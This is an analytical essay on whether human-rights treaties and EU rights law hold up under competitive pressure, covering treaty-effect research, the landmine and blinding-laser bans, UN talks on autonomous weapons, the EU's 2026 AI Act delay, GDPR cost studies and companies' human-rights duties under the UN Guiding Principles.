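Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covered 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of political office. She scored torture from one to five using the US State Department's annual country reports. She then compared countries that had ratified the relevant treaties with those that hadn't, controlling for other influences such as wealth and war.

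Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records, but violations were common. After Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was sometimes associated with a worse record than she would have expected without it. In a summary for the Wilson Quarterly, she wrote that members of the Convention against Torture had, on average, torture records almost indistinguishable from those of non-members. She suspected that some governments joined to gain credit, knowing that hardly anyone would check whether they complied.

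In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui described a "paradox of empty promises". They argued that governments often ratify human rights treaties for show and that some then behave worse, but that the growing legitimacy of human rights also strengthens campaigners, who do improve governments' conduct.

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because states choose which treaties to join, and those already inclined to comply are more likely to join. An example with invented numbers shows how a treaty that has no effect can appear to reduce torture. Of 100 states, 50 have decent police and a 10% chance of torturing prisoners in a given year, while the other 50 have brutal police and a 60% chance. If 40 of the first group join and only 10 of the second, the average chance of torture is 20% among members and 50% among non-members.

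Which states choose to join can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. In a 2007 article, Hathaway argued that democracies with poor human rights records hesitate to join because their own courts and voters might hold them to the treaty. A dictatorship has less to fear, so it can join and keep torturing people, which worsens the average record of the treaty's members.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons tried to separate the effects of treaties from existing differences between countries that ratify them and countries that don't. She estimated how likely each country was to ratify, partly from features such as the difficulty of its ratification procedure, which should have little direct effect on how its police behave. She then examined what followed ratification, and added case studies of countries including Chile and Israel. Treaties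 helped most in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so, where people had serious abuses to complain about and some chance of succeeding through courts or protest. People had little chance of success in stable dictatorships and less to gain in stable democracies. *Justice Lost*, a 2007 article by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, looked only at the most repressive states and found no improvement even many years after they joined treaties.

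The measurements may also mislead. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that the State Department and Amnesty International, whose reports supply most of the scores, look harder for abuse than they used to, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. A government that behaves as it did in 1980 can therefore get a worse score today.

Fariss built a statistical model that combines many sources to estimate a government's true conduct. He let the standard behind the annual reports change from year to year, but held it constant for records that researchers revise with hindsight, such as those of mass killings. By his estimates, respect for people's physical safety had improved over time, and countries that ratified the Convention against Torture behaved better than those that did not.

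David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the model depended too heavily on mass killings, which are rare. They got the same improving trend after replacing the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers, but the improvement disappeared when they gave every source similar influence. Fariss is probably right that rising standards can hide progress, but researchers still dispute how much progress there has been. These scores also mostly cover killing, torture and imprisonment, so they are of little use for judging privacy or equal treatment, the rights that welfare software and face recognition usually affect.

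In a 2019 study of what governments do after ratification, Cosette Creamer and Simmons found that repeated reporting to the UN committee on torture, which questions governments about their reports, was associated with gradual improvement. This is mildly encouraging for the Framework Convention, which also requires regular reports.

The largest review is less encouraging. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed research on treaties of every kind. Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records to find 224 statistical studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

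*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their members intended, while those on human rights, the environment and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that seemed likely to help, so Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers to use them.

This is good evidence against assuming that a signed treaty works, but pooling studies does not remove their selection problem. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported from the review that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had probably increased child labour. That conclusion is fragile because every country except the United States has joined the Convention, most within a few years, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members.

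Trade treaties succeed partly because other governments have both a reason and a way to respond to violations. If one country breaks its promise and raises a tariff, exporters elsewhere lose money and their governments can raise tariffs in return. If a government tortures its own citizens, other governments lose very little and can hardly retaliate in kind. The pressure has to come from inside the country, as Simmons found. In the SyRI case, Dutch organisations used a European treaty in a Dutch court, and no other government had to do anything.

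### The bans on blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995, states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The technology was nearly ready. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted system, which the Pentagon cancelled at about the time of the ban. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on any scale since.

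States gave up little by keeping the ban on blinding lasers. Their armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors. Their plans did not yet depend on blinding people, and a general who ordered it could expect the enemy to reply in kind. The Pentagon gave up a weapon that it had paid to develop but could easily do without.

Anti-personnel landmines were much harder to give up because armies held well over 100 million of them and relied on them to defend borders. Talks in the CCW, where any state can block a decision, produced only partial limits in 1996. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and in 1997 they agreed to stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring the mines.

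Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the campaign behind the ban. More than 50 countries once made them, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from around 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. New wars then pushed the figure back up to nearly 5,800 in 2023.

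Some states that joined the Mine Ban Treaty gave up weapons they valued. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines. The treaty may still have influenced the United States, which hardly used such mines after the Gulf War of 1991. But the United States had already stopped exporting them in 1992, so the treaty cannot explain all of the American restraint. In November 2024, the United States agreed to supply the mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

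The mine ban partly broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian troops mined large areas of Ukraine, which had promised never to use such weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the growing military threat from Russia, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and prevents a country at war from leaving until the war ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

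In December 2025, while the withdrawals were under way, 159 states voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting the landmine treaty. Only Russia voted against it, and 19 states abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The five withdrawals are better evidence of how well the treaty restrains states under threat, because a government risks much less by voting for a resolution than by leaving a border undefended.

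The five countries' withdrawals from the landmine ban are also a clear case of a rights-based rule giving way to competitive pressure. The five had kept to the ban even though Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, never joined it, and they left when they came to expect an attack. Until then, no state had withdrawn in more than 25 years, and about 160 remain in the ban. It survived where governments saw no pressing need for mines and where using them would have embarrassed a government in front of its allies, but neither condition held on Russia's border after 2022.

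### The dignity argument against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person intervening. The Framework Convention excludes national defence, so states that want new limits on these weapons have to negotiate them elsewhere.

Many opponents of autonomous weapons start from human dignity. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In this view, only someone who understands what death is and can answer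 for causing it should decide to kill a person. A machine can do neither, so the victim dies without anyone having considered whether he should. Pope Leo has called for human control over lethal decisions on similar grounds.

Older weapons do not obviously treat people any better than autonomous ones. A gunner who fires at map coordinates kills people he has never seen, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Defenders of the argument can reply that most states have banned landmines, and that a person at least chose to fire the shell. But somebody also chooses to launch an autonomous drone, so the difference is one of degree.

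The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers who are frightened or want revenge. If he is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and few families would accept those deaths so that a human could make the decision.

The dignity argument against autonomous weapons is more persuasive alongside the practical objections. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC warns that the people who use these weapons will probably not know exactly whom or what they will hit. Commanders without that knowledge will struggle to spare civilians, and courts will struggle to hold anyone responsible. The UN and the ICRC therefore want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users cannot predict, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026) reports in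 *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk asked for much the same in November. An autonomous system that shoots down missiles could remain legal under these proposals.

### How the military powers voted

Armies have a strong practical reason to want autonomous weapons. Jamming the radio link can stop a drone that needs a pilot, but not one that finds its own target. Guterres and Spoljaric said that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems" had already begun, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The Pentagon has refused Anthropic's request for assurances that the company's models would not be used in such weapons.

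The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions mainly urge states to keep talking and prepare for negotiations, and they prohibit nothing. The table compares the first committee vote, reported in *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) and by Computer Weekly, with the full Assembly's vote two years later, taken from the United Nations record.

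| | Committee vote, 2023 | General Assembly vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For / against / abstaining | 164 / 5 / 8 | 164 / 6 / 7 |
| United States | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |

Support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons remained steady. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reported 166 votes in favour in December 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported 163 in October 2026. Over the same period, the United States moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them. Poland, which was then leaving the landmine treaty, abstained in 2025.

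The United States made the same reversal on military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that it voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. In 2025 the General Assembly also demanded that humans keep control of nuclear weapons systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The United States had already agreed with China to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, so it seems to have been resisting UN rules more than seeking to let machines make those decisions.

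### The November 2026 review conference

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Supporters hoped the review conference in Geneva in November would start those talks.

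On the first day of the CCW talks, Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, and the majority kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

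The UN arms conference ended with a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

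A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol on autonomous weapons "remains a possibility", according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* in The Jerusalem Post. But Russia and the United States can each veto it in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and armies will have had two more years to come to depend on the weapons. The same forum adopted the protocol on blinding lasers under the same consensus rule, but the major powers were then willing to do without that weapon.

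Supporters could now follow Canada's example and negotiate on their own. There are enough of them to do so. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported or were open to a binding instrument, and Edwards reports that the campaign counts 130 supporters worldwide. Løvold thinks they will have to leave the CCW if they are serious.

The landmine treaty suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be worth having even without the United States, Russia and China. It could still stop many armies from buying these weapons, make exports harder and attach some stigma to their use. The landmine treaty also suggests that the ban would be most likely to fail in countries like Poland and Finland, whose main threat, Russia, would not have signed.

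### How far this carries over to AI

Blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel mines have no significant civilian use, so a state could give up either without losing anything its civilian economy needed. AI models, by contrast, are general-purpose. Software that plans a company's deliveries can also help an army plan attacks, so governments can realistically ban particular uses of AI but not the technology as a whole.

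Inspectors can also watch a government destroy a million mines. Checking that a drone cannot fire without an officer's approval would be far harder, because a drone that needs approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. A government could show inspectors the version that requires approval and install the other in wartime.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, and members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, so inspection does not guarantee compliance. But the treaty shows that governments will let foreigners inspect a valuable civilian industry if they want a ban badly enough. For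 AI, the nearest equivalent would be inspecting large data centres, which are easier to find than software.

AI's commercial value makes it harder to restrain in one way, because companies that earn money from a technology lobby against limits on it, and few companies ever depended on landmines. But treaties have worked best in trade, where members can withhold benefits from a country that cheats. Conditions for market access use the same leverage. It is uncertain whether they would work for rights as they have for tariffs, because a government may accept lower sales more readily than outside interference in its police or army.

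The record best supports narrow bans on uses of AI whose victims can complain, in countries whose courts will take those complaints seriously. It offers much less support for the hope that human-rights law could slow a contest between the United States and China over the most capable models. The Baltic states kept to the landmine ban until they feared an invasion, and many American and Chinese officials already describe losing the AI race as a comparable danger.

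## Whether Europe's rights protections survived competitive pressure

The European Union has some of the strongest rights law in the world, and its leaders fear falling behind the United States and China in AI. It has less excuse for giving way than Finland had with landmines, because regulating hiring software does not expose it to invasion. If rights rules cannot withstand competitive pressure there, they are unlikely to withstand it elsewhere.

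### How the EU reopened the AI Act

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind economically, partly because of its digital rules. The following July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there was no pause or grace period.

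Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a pause. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it promised to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and its position as "the AI continent". It also gave the practical reason that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them.

The Commission estimated that its changes would save between €297 million and €433 million, which is less than one euro for each person in the EU. This estimate leaves out any extra sales or faster development. The changes were meant to help Europe compete, but the largest American technology companies together invested more than the estimated savings on an average day in 2025. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature".

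The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on 7 May, and two committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). In the final vote on 16 June, support fell to 423, with 57 against and 174 abstentions. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, lists the right-wing Patriots for Europe alongside French liberals and Socialists among those who withheld support, so the drop does not show how many members wanted stronger rights protection.

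The governments approved the new law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Start in August 2026 | Start once standards or other support are ready | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products, such as lifts | Start in August 2027 | Start once standards or other support are ready | Start on 2 August 2028 |
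| Systems whose provider declares them harmless despite a listed use | Provider must register them publicly | No registration | Provider must register them, with fewer details |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must take steps to support it |
| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

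### What the delay does to people's protection

The delay will be permanent for some systems. Under Article 111 (EUR-Lex), the high-risk duties do not cover a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Once a company has sold one copy, it can keep selling identical ones. An employer could buy a hiring program in 2029 that has never met the requirements, if the developer first sold it in November 2027. The 2024 Act contained a similar exemption, but the later start date extends it to products first sold during another 16 months.

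EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital-rights groups, points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to rush systems out before December 2027. The effect depends on what regulators count as a significant change, because developers revise most AI software often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not changed, so a city's welfare-fraud software would eventually lose the exemption, but a private employer's hiring software might not.

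The most closely contested protection was the public register, which lets outsiders see when a provider has declared a listed system harmless. The Commission wanted to abolish the duty to register. EDRi argues that regulators would then not have known whom to ask for documents. Parliament and the governments kept the register but dropped two items from each entry: the countries where the provider sells the system and a summary of the provider's reasons for considering it harmless. The provider must still state which legal exemption it relies on. Campaigners can therefore find out that a company has exempted its product, but will have trouble judging whether the company was right.

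Fundamental rights impact assessments also survived, despite pressure from industry to remove them. An organisation that has already written a data protection assessment may now quote or refer to it instead of repeating the work. EDRi accepts this where the two assessments really overlap, but fears that some organisations will treat a document about data security as if it covered every right. The larger loss is that the duty now starts only in December 2027, because the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains it. Missing technical standards do not explain this delay well, since a city can write down whom its software might harm without an engineering standard.

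Two other changes are harder to classify. The EU moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into the law on machine safety, after what EDRi describes as intense pressure from industry and the German government. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law by August 2028. But machine safety law deals with injuries. A factory system that sets the pace of work and tracks which workers fall behind can affect their privacy without injuring anyone.

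The EU also let more organisations use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. EDRi fears that this will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. Yet South Wales Police lost in court partly because they had not checked whether their face-recognition software was biased, and a force can hardly check for racial bias without knowing the race of the people in its tests. The change could help the people rights law is meant to protect, if regulators enforce the conditions on deleting the data and not sharing it.

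The ban on sexual images strengthened the Act. It covers apps designed to undress people in photographs, and general image generators that can foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. Parliament had insisted on the ban, and its negotiator Michael McNamara presented it as a way to act against AI that compromises "fundamental rights or human dignity", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Like the ban on blinding lasers, it required legislators to give up little, because hardly anyone defends such apps and no country expects them to help it win the AI race. EDRi did not oppose the aim but objected that legislators had rushed the ban through the wrong procedure. It added that European companies may still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home.

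### A retreat, a delay or too little relief?

EDRi calls the whole law a "rollback". It describes a pattern in which companies first present safeguards as burdens, then ask for "targeted" simplification and end up with delays and exceptions. It worries most about the precedent, because companies now know they can reopen a law after it is adopted but before it applies. The consumer organisation BEUC is milder in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). It welcomes the survival of stricter rules for credit scoring and insurance pricing, but sees "significant setbacks" and room for more deregulation.

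The EU institutions say they changed the timetable and kept the protection. In the preamble, they say that delays in standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The facts support this explanation. Hanane Taidi, who represents the companies that test products for compliance, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Without those authorities, nobody could approve the testing companies. Enforcing the rules on time would have meant punishing firms for not following standards that did not exist. But governments caused this problem by missing the deadline, and people affected by AI systems have 16 months less protection as a result.

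Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the EU gave companies too little. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they leave the Act's design unchanged. The planned standards have to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may be almost meaningless in another. Few testing bodies are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once. Companies that volunteer to test a system under a regulator's supervision are protected from fines if they act in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm and receive no financial reward.

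Raposo also argues that complicated rules do not protect rights well because they favour whoever has the most lawyers. This is her best point, and a rights advocate could accept it. But it supports clearer duties, and she does not show that these would be less burdensome. She praises the ban on sexual images for fixing a specific problem.

The EU had to move some of the dates because standards were late, but that does not explain why the Commission tried to abolish the register or why the machinery industry got its own arrangement. Politicians also openly cited competition. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the negotiator Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button" so that Europe could become an AI continent. By postponing protections and giving competitiveness as a reason, legislators let competitive pressure weaken those protections, even if they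 also had a better reason.

Those applying the pressure did not get everything they asked for, however. The prohibitions, the register and the impact assessments are still law. The winter of 2027 will provide a better test. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, the institutions' explanation will no longer be believable.

### The separate proposal on data protection

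The Commission proposed a second law on the same day to amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029. The second law matters more for rights than the first, because the GDPR already applies and people use it every day.

The most disputed change concerned the definition of personal data. Companies often replace names with codes, and the Commission proposed that such data should not count as personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the people in it. The GDPR covers only personal data, so people would lose all their rights under it over any data the new definition excluded. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

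The governments refused to change the existing definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They did support easier rules for AI training, including the use of sensitive data with safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the result as simplification, while Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) summarises it as more AI training and less data protection.

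Privacy advocates and businesses are both unhappy, for opposite reasons. The privacy group noyb's *KI* criticized a leaked draft from the Irish government, which was chairing the talks. It accused Ireland of putting AI companies' profits above Europeans' fundamental rights and called the plan "digital expropriation". The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv made the opposite complaint in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, whose title means that the governments are backing away from simplifying the GDPR.

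Final negotiations cannot begin until Parliament agrees on its position, which it had not done by late October. In November, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the right to see their own data to defend their rights at work. The governments' refusal to narrow the definition is one of the clearer cases of a rights rule holding under pressure, but it is a negotiating position that they could still trade away.

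### What the GDPR cost

The high-risk duties in the AI Act have never applied, so nobody can measure their cost. Economists have closely studied the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. In their 2018 working paper, they estimated that after the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%, both relative to the United States. If, hypothetically, European deals had grown by 10% while American deals grew by 30%, this method would count the difference as a European fall of about 15%.

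The comparison is reasonable, but it covers only about four months under the new law. Investors may have waited to see how regulators would behave and then come back. American venture capital also boomed in 2018 for reasons unrelated to European privacy law, which makes European investment look as if it declined when the two are compared.

A 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

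Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss alone would not matter much. The estimate depends mainly on the apps that nobody launched, a few of which might have become popular. The GDPR's effect is also hard to separate from that of Google's own decisions, because Google tightened its technical requirements for apps in the same year and the store has no large group of apps unaffected by the GDPR for comparison. Finally, the study does not put a value on privacy, so an app that closed because it could not survive without selling its users' locations is counted only as a loss.

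In the study most relevant to AI, Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. They reported in 2024 that European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to similar American firms. They estimated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Draghi used that figure in September 2025, when he also asked the EU to pause the high-risk part of the AI Act. But the GDPR requires firms to limit the data they store, so part of this estimated cost is an intended effect of the law.

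The GDPR may also have helped large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, such as Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had largely faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. The rise in concentration fits Raposo's warning about who benefits from complicated rules, but its later decline is a reason to distrust studies that stop after a few months.

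### Does rights law explain Europe's lag in AI?

Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The GDPR studies make it plausible that data protection contributed to this gap, but they do not measure its effect on AI. They cover start-ups, apps and cloud storage, mostly before companies began building large language models. Those models depend on computing power and capital at least as much as on personal data.

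Europe's lag also predates the GDPR. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when it took effect in 2018. This does not rule out privacy law as a cause, because the EU has had a data protection law since 1995. But the GDPR also applies to American companies when they serve people in Europe, so it does not by itself give them an advantage there. They benefit from being able to grow first at home, in a huge market with one language and no general federal privacy law.

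The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, that other causes matter more than regulation. Europe's market is split between 27 countries, its investors have less money for risky companies, its bankruptcy laws punish failure and it attracts fewer skilled migrants. Draghi named several of the same problems. Even if Europe repealed the GDPR, its founders would still find it harder to raise a billion euros than founders in San Francisco.

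Berjon goes further in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, calling good regulation a precondition of competitiveness because people invest in markets they trust. That may be true of some industries, but there is less evidence that privacy law has attracted AI investment to Europe than that it has deterred some. Rights law probably imposes a real cost, heaviest for small firms, and removing it would probably close only a small part of the gap.

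### Whether EU rules spread abroad

Bradford also coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Sometimes companies follow the rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and sometimes other governments copy them. Either would make rights rules less of a competitive disadvantage for Europe, since its rivals would follow them too.

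The GDPR influenced both laws and company practices outside Europe, though less completely than its admirers suggest. Many countries passed similar laws. In 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved legal responsibility for 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia and elsewhere away from its Irish company, which kept those users outside the GDPR. Companies can choose whether to extend the protections beyond Europe, and they decide based on how much it would cost to treat users elsewhere differently.

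The parts of the AI Act most likely to spread beyond Europe are those about how developers build a model, because training a second one for Europe would be very expensive. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The duties that matter most to a benefit claimant or a job applicant will probably spread very little, because they fall on whoever uses the system in Europe.

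Governments have copied the Act more cautiously than they copied the GDPR. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" systems and encourages companies to assess effects on basic rights, but its fines are small and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's has stalled. In the United States, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but then postponed it, and President Trump later criticised it in an executive order against state AI laws. The EU's postponement gives hesitant governments another reason to wait.

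The American government has also put pressure on the EU directly. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that hit American technology companies, and in August he also threatened to restrict chip exports. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, went to Brussels and linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for breaking the EU's law on online platforms. Within weeks the United States threatened to retaliate against European companies, including Mistral, and barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

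The Commission has insisted that it will not negotiate its digital rules in trade talks. It is difficult to show that American pressure caused the delay to the AI Act, because most of the threats concerned digital taxes and the laws on platforms and competition, and European companies wanted the delay for their own reasons. While the threats continued, the EU banned sexual image generators, and national governments backed keeping the GDPR's definition of personal data.

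Enforcement has not stopped either. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, includes an autumn 2026 report that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and the July amendments gave its AI Office more systems to supervise. The Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, so officials who want to fine an American developer will have to persuade colleagues seeking lower tariffs.

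## Whether rights duties restrain AI companies

Most of the EU AI Act's duties do not apply yet, so the evidence on whether rights rules restrain AI companies comes mainly from data protection orders and companies' voluntary promises. The usual standard for judging a company's conduct is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which cover firms of every size in every country.

### What the Guiding Principles ask of a company

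Suppose a company develops welfare-fraud software and sells it to a city. Under the Guiding Principles, which the United Nations published with a commentary, the company should do six things:

1. Its most senior managers approve a public policy on human rights, and make sure that staff incentives, purchasing and lobbying do not undermine it.
2. Before launch, and regularly afterwards, it assesses how the software could harm people's rights. It consults those it might affect, such as people who receive benefits.
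3. It acts on the findings and gives particular staff the responsibility and the budget to do so.
4. It tracks whether the changes worked, using feedback from the people affected as well as its own figures.
5. It reports enough for outsiders to judge its response.
6. If it caused or contributed to harm, it helps to put the harm right.

Steps 2 to 5 make up human rights due diligence. The company has to look for risks to other people, not only risks to itself such as lawsuits. The severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and how far anyone can undo it, as in HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method. The company cannot offset a harm with good works elsewhere, so paying for computer lessons would not make up for an eviction.

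A company's duties also depend on its part in the harm. If the developer trained the software on biased data, it contributed to the wrongful flags and should stop contributing to them. If the city uses well-made software to harass a critic, the developer did not contribute, but its product still links it to the harm. The developer should then use whatever leverage it has over the city, such as the terms of the contract, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. This duty is demanding for AI developers because their customers decide how to use most models.

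Companies' responsibility to respect human rights applies even where a government neglects its own duties, but the UN Guiding Principles that set it out are not binding by themselves. A company that ignores them may therefore face no penalty, while a rival that follows them pays for specialists and consultation and may launch later. Chatham House recommends that companies recruit human-rights experts to their AI ethics teams and give people a way to seek remedy for decisions made with AI, but neither measure helps a company win a race for technical dominance.

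### A human-rights test for language models

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turned the assessment step into a procedure engineers can run on a model. The assessor first picks a task in which the model could plausibly affect rights, then designs metrics for how often the model behaves badly and how much that matters, and finally interprets the results for each right. The assessor waits until this last stage to consider whether the harm can be undone, because that depends on who uses the model and not on what the model writes.

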